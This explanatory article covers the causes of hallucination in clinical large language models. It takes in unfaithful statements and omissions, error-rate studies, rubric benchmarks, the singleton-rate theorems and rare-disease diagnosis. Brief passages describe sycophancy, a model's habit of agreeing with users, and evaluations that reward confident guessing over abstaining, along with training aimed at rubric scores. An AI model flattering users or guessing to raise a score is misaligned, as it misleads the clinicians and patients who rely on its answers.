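# Causes of hallucination in clinical large language models

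## What hallucination means in a clinical language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Clinicians use these models to summarise medical records, draft notes from recorded visits and look up treatments, and patients use them to ask questions about their health. Much of the resulting text is accurate, but some of it contains hallucinations. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the material supplied to the model does not support. For example, a summary may list a drug that the patient never took, or an answer may cite a guideline that no medical body issued.

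### How a model arrives at a sentence

After the words "The patient is allergic to", a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). "Penicillin" may get a high probability, "latex" a lower one and "Tuesday" almost none. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. No step in this loop checks whether the patient has an allergy.

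The probabilities come from training. Pretraining, the first stage, adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) point out in *A practical risk framework for large language model use* that the model picks up broad knowledge from that text, along with its mistakes and outdated statements. It has no information from after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. Penicillin is the drug allergy clinicians record most often, so a pretrained model will tend to complete the example sentence with that word, whoever the patient is.

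Post-training is all the training that follows. One part is fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as clinical notes with summaries. Another is learning from ratings or rewards, in which people or programs score the model's answers and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and also gives it habits. A model fine-tuned on summaries that all have an allergy line will usually write one. Sharpton and colleagues describe a less desirable habit, sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with the user and avoid contradiction.

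In ordinary use the model stays the same from one patient to the next, and only the prompt changes. The prompt is everything the model receives when it answers: instructions, question, patient record and any other documents. If the record says "Allergies: prawns", the probability of "prawns" rises and should overtake that of "penicillin". Many systems also use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents, such as current guidelines, and adds the best matches to the prompt. Retrieval can supply facts that the training text lacked. The review *Large language models in healthcare* reports that it fails when the documents are incomplete, outdated or irrelevant, and Sharpton and colleagues add that a model can misread a good source.

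### Factual errors, unfaithful statements and omissions

In early research on automatic summarisation, "hallucination" meant text that departed from the source document. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the word came to cover factually wrong statements in general. Clinical writers adopted both senses, so *Do No Harm?* (2026), a study of medical chatbots on the web, sorts clinical hallucinations into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness. A checker needs medical knowledge to find the first kind and the patient's record to find the second.

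A factual error contradicts established medical knowledge. *Black Box Warning*, a late 2023 paper on infectious diseases consultation, describes a dangerous example. GPT-3.5 gave a detailed, well-organised plan for managing cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain, in a patient with HIV. The plan recommended starting antiretroviral drugs immediately, although a randomised trial had already found that this increases mortality in these patients compared with deferred treatment. Checking the plan against the patient's record could not have revealed the error.

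An unfaithful statement contradicts the record the model was supposed to use, or has no support in it. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected physicians' comments on a summarising tool that ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 inside Epic, a widely used record system. One physician noticed that a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, was "severe" in a cardiology note but "moderate" in the summary. Both grades are medically plausible, so the error can only be found by checking the note.

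*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) repeats an older distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add information the source does not contain. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, report a case of added content from their cardiology clinic in Amsterdam. A patient had described their cancer history during the visit, and the draft note included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy". This addition is a hallucination even if an oncologist would agree with it, because the reader takes the note as an account of what happened during the visit. Conversely, a summary that copies a wrong drug from the record is faithful to the record, even though it is false about the patient.

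An omission is something clinically important that the output leaves out. In the Epic test, a summary did not mention that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarised notes listed it. Every sentence in such a summary can be true, but some authors still count omissions as hallucinations. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), for example, makes "critical clinical omission" one of its eight categories. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, treat the two separately. Their clinicians looked for hallucinations by checking each sentence of a note against the transcript of the visit, and for omissions by checking each sentence of the transcript against the note. Separating the two is better because a combined figure would hide which check had found the errors.

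Omissions matter even though they are counted separately from hallucinations. Leaving out a contraindication (a reason not to give a treatment) can harm a patient as much as inventing one, and the physicians in the Epic test commented on missing information far more often than on hallucinations.

Some authors prefer to call all false output "confabulation". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that a hallucination is a sensory experience, which a language model cannot have, whereas confabulation is the psychiatric term for producing false details without recognising them as false or intending to deceive. "Hallucination" remains the usual word in the research literature.

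### What each clinical use invites

When a model summarises a record, the facts it needs are mostly in the prompt, so the typical failures are unfaithful statements and omissions. Omissions are more likely when the record is long. The Epic tool, for example, could handle only 8,192 tokens of input and output together, and one physician complained that it had covered just two notes. Even with a larger limit, omissions far outnumbered hallucinations in a test of Gemini 2.5 Pro listed in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*

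When a note is drafted from a recorded visit, speech recognition software transcribes the conversation, and a language model turns the transcript into a note for the clinician to sign. Errors can enter during transcription. Meijer and de Jong saw the stomach drug pantoprazole transcribed as "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. A language model could faithfully copy such an error into the note. Other mistakes look ordinary, so a clinician skimming the note would have no reason to question them. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a test on simulated medication histories, the system recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known".

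Clinicians often ask general questions about a dose or a treatment without providing a patient record. The model then answers from what it retained from training and whatever retrieval finds, so factual errors are the main risk. The survey *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026) lists such errors, including incorrect doses, fabricated diseases and citations to research that does not exist.

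Patients' questions carry the same risk, and they may also omit important details because people outside medicine do not always know which ones matter. Agarwal, Jin and colleagues gathered health questions from three public collections for *MEDHALU* and found many vague or incomplete. In the collection on medicines, the average question was about seven words long. A question that short rarely mentions pregnancy, kidney disease or the patient's other drugs, so a model that answers anyway has to make assumptions about each.

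### Where an error can begin

Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, groups the causes of hallucination under data, model and prompt. The "model" category is too broad for tracing a clinical error because it covers both misreading a record and guessing when the model should have declined to answer. Splitting it in two gives four stages in total: training, the prompt, the reading of the prompt (the computation that turns the prompt into probabilities), and the choice between answering and abstaining (declining to answer or stating that the answer is not known). The example sentence can go wrong at any of these stages.

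| Stage | Possible cause | How the allergy sentence could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A fact is too rare in the training text | The patient's unusual allergy hardly occurs in the text, so the model favours "penicillin" |
| Training | The training text is false, outdated or contradictory | Old documents list a drug as safe for people with the allergy, and newer ones warn against it |
| Training | Fine-tuning teaches a misleading pattern | Every example summary names an allergy, even where the note behind it has none |
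| Prompt | The record, the question or a retrieved document contains a false detail | A clerk entered the penicillin allergy in the wrong patient's record |
| Prompt | The question is ambiguous or incomplete | The user asks about "her allergy", and the record covers a mother and her baby daughter |
| Reading of the prompt | The model misreads negation, time order or cause | The record has "no penicillin allergy", and the summary lacks the "no" |
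| Answering or abstaining | The model's confidence exceeds its accuracy | The record has no allergy entry, and the model names a likely drug instead of reporting the gap |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that next-word pretraining produces false statements even when the training text contains no errors. Bad training text therefore cannot fully explain hallucination. Pretraining produces these false statements because some facts follow no pattern from which a model could infer them. A model can learn the rules of spelling from many examples, but no rule predicts a person's birthday, so the model can only guess a birthday that is missing from its training text.

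A gap in a model's knowledge does harm only when the model answers anyway. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, each gave a different wrong expansion. They attribute this behaviour partly to the way developers score models. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing than by abstaining. Answering instead of abstaining thus contributes to many errors that began earlier, and a single false sentence may have more than one cause.

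This last stage also bears on whether hallucination is inevitable. Cossio sets out a proof that every computable model, however long it is trained, will give a wrong output for some input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The two conflict less than they seem to, because the proof counts any output other than the one correct answer as wrong, including "I don't know". It rules out a model that answers every question correctly, but a model that leaves some questions unanswered and states nothing false is still possible in principle.

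Wrong answers that look alike may have different causes. Asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, a model may reply "KRAS G12C" on one run, which is correct, and "KRAS G12D" on the next, with identical instructions. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves the word "confabulation" for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily in this way. The paper separates these from wrong answers that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained a common misconception, and it describes grouping the two under one name as unhelpful. The distinction helps in correcting errors, because asking the same question several times can expose confabulations but will tend to miss errors the model repeats consistently.

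### How medical hallucination differs from the general kind

Medical language makes false statements sound more credible than they might elsewhere. *Do No Harm?* observes that clinical hallucinations use specialist vocabulary and coherent logic, so non-experts miss subtle flaws. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of how evaluators score medical answers, includes an example in which a patient with acute diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel, is told they need surgery to remove part of it. Surgeons do perform that operation in some complicated cases, but the statement is wrong as a general rule, and a reader has to know when the operation is appropriate to notice the error.

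Medical knowledge also changes. A recommendation can be correct when a model's training text ends and wrong a year later, after a new trial or a revised guideline, yet the model will word it the same way. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* points out that a statement must be true, apply clinically and hold in the particular context, which makes automated checking of medical claims difficult.

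Agarwal and colleagues tested how well readers can spot hallucinations. They gave health questions with answers, many of them false, to 30 people with medical training and 30 without, and asked which answers contained hallucinations. They scored the replies by macro-F1, a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect judge. The experts scored 0.70 and the laypeople 0.57. On the longer, more personal questions that members of the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine, the experts scored 0.57 and the laypeople 0.47. GPT-3.5 had written the false answers on request, so they may be easier or harder to spot than mistakes that arise in ordinary use. The experts said they relied on their own knowledge and on trusted references such as the clinical service UpToDate and the website of Britain's National Health Service.

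## Confirming that an output is false and measuring how often it happens

Even medically trained readers miss many hallucinations, so a quick read by one clinician cannot establish whether an output is accurate or how often a model makes errors. Researchers instead choose a reference for what is true, split the output into single claims, and have clinicians label each claim against the reference. They also measure how far the clinicians agree and grade how much harm each error could do. Studies carry out these steps differently, which is a large part of why one reports hallucinations in 1.5% of sentences and another in 90% of answers.

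### From an output to a labelled error

Researchers confirm that a statement is unfaithful by comparing it with the record or transcript, and that it is factually wrong by comparing it with a guideline or the research behind one. Where no guideline covers the case, they turn to a panel of specialists, who may disagree. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) describes an earlier comparison of chatbots in which three orthodontists served as the reference and agreed only moderately with one another.

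The measured error rate depends on how the output is split, because one sentence can hold several claims. "Takes lisinopril 10 mg daily for high blood pressure, no drug allergies" contains five, about the drug, the dose, the frequency, the reason and the allergies. If only the dose disagrees with the record, the error rate is 20% by claim and 100% by sentence. Two clinicians then label each claim or sentence independently, and a third, usually more senior, settles disagreements.

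How often the first two agreed is itself a result. Raw agreement can mislead when one label is much commoner than the other, because reviewers who label at random will then often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Kappa can be low even when reviewers agree on most items. In *When Rubrics Fail*, pairs of reviewers judged whether errors inserted into medical answers could change a patient's diagnosis or management. Where the error made a fact or an instruction plainly wrong, they agreed on 84% of the items. But they answered "yes" 87% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 77% of the items (0.87² + 0.13²), which makes kappa only about 0.3.

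Safety seems particularly hard to agree on. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study from Nigeria, clinicians who rated health advice agreed less about its safety (kappa 0.44 to 0.50) than about its other qualities.

The simplest way to grade severity is to ask whether the error could change the diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. Finer scales come from other safety fields. Asgari and colleagues adapted a scheme for medical devices that combines the likelihood of an error with its possible consequence, which ranges from a passing inconvenience for one patient to the deaths of several. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapts failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, which engineers use to rank the ways a system can fail.

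### Hallucinations and omissions in GPT-4's notes

Asgari and colleagues followed the whole procedure in what they believed was the largest manual check of generated clinical notes up to 2025. They gave the June 2023 version of GPT-4 transcripts of mock primary care consultations, and varied the prompt and the workflow across 18 experiments of 25 consultations each. Fifty doctors checked the resulting 450 notes, with two doctors reviewing each note.

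The notes contained 12,999 sentences, and the doctors found hallucinations in 191 of them (1.47%). They rated 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. Fabrications accounted for 43% of the hallucinations, and another 30% negated a clinically relevant fact. Major hallucinations appeared most often in the plan, the part of a note that lists next steps for colleagues and the patient. The doctors also checked 49,590 transcript sentences and found 1,712 clinically relevant ones (3.45%) that the notes had left out. They rated 286 of these omissions (16.7%) as major.

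The 1.47% is an average over good and bad set-ups. In one experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. The 25 notes written this way contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the study's total, whereas one of the best set-ups produced three in 25 notes. In another experiment, clinicians wrote the notes, which had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

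All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first prompts and whose senior clinicians made the final decisions on labels. The study also tested only one model, which is now several generations old, so its method is more useful today than its exact rates.

### Rates per sentence and rates per note

Clinicians sign whole notes, and a low error rate per sentence can still mean that many notes contain an error. If each sentence has a probability *p* of being false, independently of the others, a note of *n* sentences contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 40-sentence note with *p* = 1.5%, that probability is 1 − 0.985⁴⁰, or about 45%.

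The notes in the GPT-4 study were shorter, averaging 29 sentences. The same formula implies that about 35% of them contained a hallucination and about 17% contained a major one. The real shares were probably lower because errors tend to cluster. A poor prompt or a garbled transcript can cause several errors in one note, so the same total number of errors affects fewer notes.

The study's two headline rates also have different denominators. The 3.45% omission rate is a share of transcript sentences, while the 1.47% hallucination rate is a share of note sentences. A transcript averaged 110 sentences, including greetings and small talk that no note should contain. The omission rate is a little over twice the hallucination rate, but the ratio changes when both kinds of error are counted per note.

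| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number found in 450 notes | 191 | 1,712 |
| Rate as published | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Share rated major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

By this count, omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations. A hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission was, as Asgari and colleagues stress, but the notes still had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

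Such choices make published rates hard to compare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites reported hallucination rates ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%. Original measurements also seem scarce. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) is a scoping review, which maps the evidence on a subject. It includes 21 of the 2,051 records found in its search. Only five of the 21 were empirical studies or model evaluations, and the rest were reviews, conceptual papers and opinion pieces. Of the five, two mainly tested retrieval systems and one dealt with software that supports students' learning. The five do not include the study by Asgari and colleagues, so the count depends partly on the review's search terms and criteria.

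### Harmful advice and the share due to omissions

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) presents a benchmark for medical advice that counts both harmful recommendations and harmful omissions. It uses 100 cases based on electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care physician writes to a specialist with a question about a patient. For each case, the researchers listed things a doctor might do, sensible or not, such as ordering a urine test or prescribing an opioid. The lists contain 4,249 options in total.

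Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every option from 1 to 9. Leaving out an option rated 7 or higher was an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower was an error of commission. A rating of 9 meant that leaving out the option could cause severe harm, and a rating of 1 meant that recommending it could. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

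In one case, a patient with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting the oncologist and referring the patient urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion, with protective drugs beforehand. The study presents GPT-5.5's answer as the stronger one.

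The 2026 version of the study covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval. Depending on the system, the advice had potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the retrieval tools had the lowest rates. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The researchers also scored a hypothetical plan that recommended nothing, which had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any of the models had.

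Some of the omissions may be artefacts of the scoring. A language model matched each answer to the list of options, and it often recorded an omission when the answer implied an action without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not treat as part of the question. On the other hand, the grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (kappa 0.80 against 0.78), and the unanimity rule limited how many severe errors were counted. Wu and colleagues caution that the percentages describe selected cases and are not rates of harm in clinics. Still, the margin is wide enough that counting only hallucinations would probably miss most of the potential for severe harm in such advice.

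A study of patients' questions found rates in a similar range. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that Draelos and colleagues put 222 such questions to versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B and judged 5% to 13% of the answers unsafe.

### Whether a clinical inference is a hallucination

Doctors interpret what patients say when they write notes, and checkers disagree about how much interpretation a model may add. *Beyond Literal Summarization*, a paper from the company Augnito, argues that literal checking greatly exaggerates the hallucination rate. In its experiment, a language model judged the notes from 100 consultations twice. When told to flag every claim that the transcript did not state explicitly, the judge found a mean hallucination rate of 35.2%. When told to accept paraphrases, equivalent drug names and reasonable clinical inferences, and given medical reference data to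 consult, it found a rate of 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

Part of the argument is plainly right, because the literal judge flagged statements that were neither false nor unsupported. One patient took Zestril, and the judge flagged "lisinopril", the drug's generic name. It also flagged "postprandial" pain, although the patient had described pain after eating.

The lenient judge, however, also accepted two statements that were unfaithful to the transcript, even if they made medical sense. One was a recommendation to consider referral to a gastroenterologist, which the doctor never made. The other was "alert, in no acute distress", which the judge accepted as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, although the transcript contains no vital signs.

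Diagnoses are harder to classify. The doctor never named peptic ulcer disease but did order a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers, so it is fair to infer that the doctor suspected it. But the note lists the disease as a diagnosis, without "suspected" or "possible". A separate label for inferred claims would let a study report such cases openly instead of forcing them into one category or the other.

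The close match between 9.1% and 10.4% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two averages can agree even if the judge and the annotators flagged different claims. The paper does not name the model that wrote the notes or describe the annotators. Its sample note records a "15 pack-year" smoking history, but the patient had said only that he smoked for about 15 years, and pack-years also depend on the number of cigarettes smoked per day.

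### One rate for errors of unequal severity

Allaf and Ozcan object to the convention of counting an answer as hallucinated if it contains any unsupported element, whether an untraceable citation or an invented treatment. In May and June 2026 they asked five models without web access (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) 100 orthodontic questions each. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained a hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) contained an error that could alter a treatment decision, such as a detailed description of a clinical protocol that does not exist. Citation problems made up much of the difference. In 78 answers, the only fault was a citation that the researchers' software had failed to check because a database request failed. Counting those answers as free of hallucination lowers the overall rate to 74.2%.

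Grading by severity also changed the comparison between models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall rate, at 73%, and Llama 3.3 had the highest, at 100%. Rates of clinically consequential errors ranged only from 10% to 16%, and no two models differed reliably, although the test was too small to rule out a real difference. The overall ranking mostly reflected how the models cited sources. Llama 3.3 gave 10.8 citations per answer, and searches of two bibliographic databases found no match for 48.9% of them. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3.0 per answer, with no match for 15.8%.

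Of the 100 questions, 45 deliberately mentioned something that does not exist, so neither 89.8% nor 13.0% is a rate for ordinary use. On the other 55 questions, 5 of 275 answers (1.8%) had a clinically consequential error. That figure is a minimum, because under the coding rules an invented protocol could be counted only on the 45 questions with a planted falsehood.

Allaf and Ozcan chose which errors to count as clinical, and also tested several other definitions. The overall rate was always higher than the clinical rate, but the ratio ranged from 2.1 to 7.9 depending on the definition. Citations are the most debatable case, because an invented study can persuade a patient to accept a treatment even if the advice around it is sound. Two clinicians reviewed fabricated evidence for *When Rubrics Fail*. Half of their judgements were that it could change diagnosis or management, and they agreed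 on only two of nine examples.

### Whether benchmark scores register errors

HealthBench, OpenAI's health evaluation, gives a score rather than an error rate. It consists of about 5,000 health conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote rubrics. A rubric lists the criteria for one conversation, each worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model checks an answer against each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, scored 0.61 on a sample of 500 conversations, but this does not mean that 61% of its statements were true. For example, a wrong drug dose does not lower the score if no criterion mentions the dose.

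*When Rubrics Fail* tested how often that happens. The researchers took o3's answers, had another model insert a single error into each, and scored both versions with the same rubric. The inserted errors were of 13 kinds, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and omissions. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined a sample of 117 pairs. In 80.3% of their judgements, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

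The most common result was a tie, in which the rubric gave both versions the same score. The summary measure was the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, plus half the share of ties. A perfect rubric would reach 1, and one that could not tell the versions apart would reach 0.5. HealthBench reached 0.599, so the original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than it scored lower. HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 tasks written by physicians, was close to 0.5. It has about two criteria per question, against eleven in HealthBench, so it checks fewer facts.

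The rubrics detected wrong doses and thresholds, such as an incorrect blood pressure target, less often than most other errors. Every reviewer who saw one of these errors judged that it could change diagnosis or management. Rubric writers can foresee that an answer might fail to send a patient to hospital, but they cannot list every number that might be wrong. A separate experiment with pairs of correct and hallucinated answers supports this explanation. When the researchers removed the criteria that check specific facts, the share of the hardest pairs that tied rose from 3.6% to 39%.

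These inserted errors may differ from the ones models make unprompted, and nobody had verified that o3's original answers were free of mistakes. Still, the result limits what a high HealthBench score can show about hallucination. Some developers also train models to earn high rubric scores, and this training does not penalize errors that no criterion covers.

Checking each claim against web searches caught many of the errors that the rubrics had missed. In 380 pairs with tied scores, the checker selected the inserted error as a claim to verify 88.7% of the time, then classified 87.5% of these selected errors as unsupported. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Without a clinician's review, false alarms among those flags cannot be distinguished from o3's own mistakes.

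## Facts too rare in the training data to be learned

A model's errors can come from false training text, but also from true text that mentions a fact too rarely for the model to learn it. Kalai and colleagues proved that error-free training text is not enough to prevent errors. Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them.

### Recognising true statements and writing them

Imagine a test made of plausible statements, half of them true and half false, in which the task is to tell them apart. Kalai and colleagues call this the "is it valid?" problem. A language model can take the test without further training, because it gives every statement a probability. A simple rule accepts the statements whose probability is above a threshold and rejects the rest. Theorem 1 shows that a model that does badly on this test must also make errors when it writes:

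err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | The probability that a statement the model writes is false |
| err_iiv | The share of the "is it valid?" test that the rule gets wrong |
| \|V\| | The number of valid statements |
| \|E\| | The number of plausible but false statements; the rule's threshold is 1 ÷ \|E\| |
| δ | Miscalibration: the difference between how often the model writes statements that the rule accepts and how often those statements occur in the source of the training text |

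Suppose that a person's birthday is missing from the training text, so the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. With 364 wrong dates, the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, so the rule rejects them all, including the true one. Because the true date makes up half of the test, err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

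The rule can make two kinds of mistake, which the proof treats separately. One is accepting a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the rule accepts it only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|. The model's probability of writing it is therefore at least twice its share of the test, which explains the factor of 2.

The other mistake is to reject true statements. If the rejected statements make up 30% of the training text, they will also make up about 30% of a well-calibrated model's output. The true ones among them can account for very little of this, because each has a probability of at most 1 ÷ |E|, so nearly all of the 30% must be false statements. The two correction terms cover the small share that true statements can take up and any failure of calibration.

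Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability in total, scaling that total up or down would improve its predictions, so training would move it that way. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but it would predict ordinary text badly and have a large δ. Post-training can move a model towards abstaining, so the theorem applies to pretrained models and doesn't set a minimum error rate for a finished clinical product.

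### The singleton rate

Theorem 3 covers a question that Theorem 1 leaves open, how hard it is to recognise a true statement, for facts that follow no pattern. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, so knowing a thousand birthdays does not help predict the next one. Abstaining also counts as a valid response.

A singleton is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate, written sr, is the number of singletons divided by *N*, the number of training examples. It estimates how often the next question will concern a fact that was missing from training. If someone removes one training example at random, sr is the probability that the remaining data lack its fact. The mathematician Alan Turing devised this estimate.

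Theorem 3 states that, whatever the training method, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2 ÷ min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − δ

Here *c* is a question, |E_c| is the number of wrong answers it has, and min|E_c| is the smallest such number across all questions. The term with *N* allows for chance in which facts the training data included. With 100 million training examples, √*N* is 10,000 and ln *N* is about 18.4, so this term is about 0.015. The table assumes a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration.

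| | Birthday, 364 wrong answers | Drug dose, 20 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Less 2 ÷ number of wrong answers | 0.005 | 0.100 |
| Less the term for chance | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Minimum error rate | 0.180 | 0.085 |

The 8.5% in the second column is only a lower limit on the error rate for doses. A random guess among 21 doses is right about 5% of the time, so guessing on the unseen 20% of questions would produce an error rate of about 19%. The theorem's second half shows that a calibrated model can do about this well. It gives an upper limit of sr − sr ÷ (max|E_c| + 1) + 13 ÷ √*N*, where max|E_c| is the largest number of wrong answers. For doses this limit is 19.2%, so the lowest achievable error rate is between 8.5% and 19.2%. For birthdays the two limits are much closer, at 18.0% and 20.1%.

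In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version that did not cover questions or abstention. The newer theorem still assumes, among other simplifications, that each fact can be worded in only one way and that the training data resemble the questions users will ask. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates where these assumptions fail.

### Medical facts with and without a pattern

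Many medical facts are related, which violates the assumption that facts are independent. A model that has learned that the kidneys remove potassium from the blood can work out that potassium may rise when the kidneys fail, even if it has rarely seen the two statements together. It can also use drug names, since drugs ending in "-pril" belong to one family of blood pressure medicines. Doses follow conventions, so an informed guess will be right more often than one time in 21. For facts like these, the singleton rate can overestimate how often a model must be wrong.

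Some medical facts, like people's birthdays, are hard to infer from other facts. A model cannot tell from the name Holt–Oram syndrome that variants in the gene TBX5 cause it. Some drug interactions depend on an unexpected property of a single drug, and a model that has not read about that property has little basis for predicting them. An individual patient's history is an extreme case because it usually appears nowhere in the training text.

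Rarity does not explain every invented fact. Kalai and colleagues point out that models often invent references, even though publications are usually mentioned many times, on authors' web pages and in other papers' reference lists. They suggest that the cause may be how a neural network represents such facts, since it stores titles less reliably than a database would.

A language model can also make errors on common text if its design cannot capture the pattern needed to get it right. One example is an old type of model that predicts each word from only the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", its only input is "out of", which does not indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two sentences are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however often they appear in its training text.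 An invented citation is therefore not enough to show that the real paper was rare in the training text.

### Experiments that vary the number of singletons

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the link by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, and the film's title, director, genre and year. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rate of false statements could stay below the singleton rate without contradicting the theorem because miscalibration also rose.

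Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, language models from around 2019, on invented biographies. The models learned faster and hallucinated less when the data contained fewer singletons. When the researchers deliberately repeated 5% of the biographies ten times each in the last third of training, the smaller T5 model's hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. The same repetition increased hallucination in the GPT-2 models, whose basic design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repetition at the start of training reduced hallucination in the GPT-2 models, but only by 8–10%.

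The 40% reduction would probably not carry over to clinical questions. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in text the models wrote freely. Their explanation is that repetition made the models overconfident about the repeated facts, so they wrote about poorly learned ones less often. When Miao and Kearns asked directly for a detail, such as a person's birthday, accuracy changed little. A clinician who asks about a rare drug has chosen the topic, so the model cannot avoid it.

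Kalai and colleagues cite these experiments as largely confirming the theorem, and two of these researchers reviewed the experimental paper for the journal. The results point in the direction the theorem predicts, but they come from small models trained on films and invented people, so they cannot be used to estimate a hallucination rate in medicine.

### Rare diseases

Rare diseases offer a natural test because they have few patients and often few publications. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a sample of 2,000 published patient cases, each reduced to a list of findings such as seizures or short stature. Each model proposed five diagnoses in order of likelihood. The table shows how often the first diagnosis was correct for diseases affecting at least one person in 100,000 and for rarer ones, which the paper calls ultra-rare.

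| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| MedGemma-27B, a medical model | 37.4% | 3.7% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Program that matches findings to disease profiles | 31.4% | 25.6% |

The 2026 DeepSeek models did much better on ultra-rare diseases than the small models, but they still got less than half as many right as in the group of more common diseases. Reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points on the ultra-rare cases that DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered both with and without it.

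A few well-known diseases exaggerate the gap in accuracy between less rare and ultra-rare diseases. Neurofibromatosis type 1 accounted for about a third of the less rare cases in the full collection. When Jiang and colleagues gave every disease equal weight, the small models' accuracy on the less rare group fell from about 40% to about 10%. The models were still two to six times as accurate on that group as on ultra-rare diseases.

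Jiang and colleagues argue that the models failed to use the evidence they were given, since the matching program did better with the same findings. But the program also had a written profile of every disease, whereas a language model must rely on what it learned about the diseases in training. The program's better results could therefore equally be explained by gaps in the models' knowledge. The program's accuracy is also uncertain, because some profiles drew on the same publications as the test cases. A stricter correction for this overlap reduced its score on ultra-rare diseases to 5.2%.

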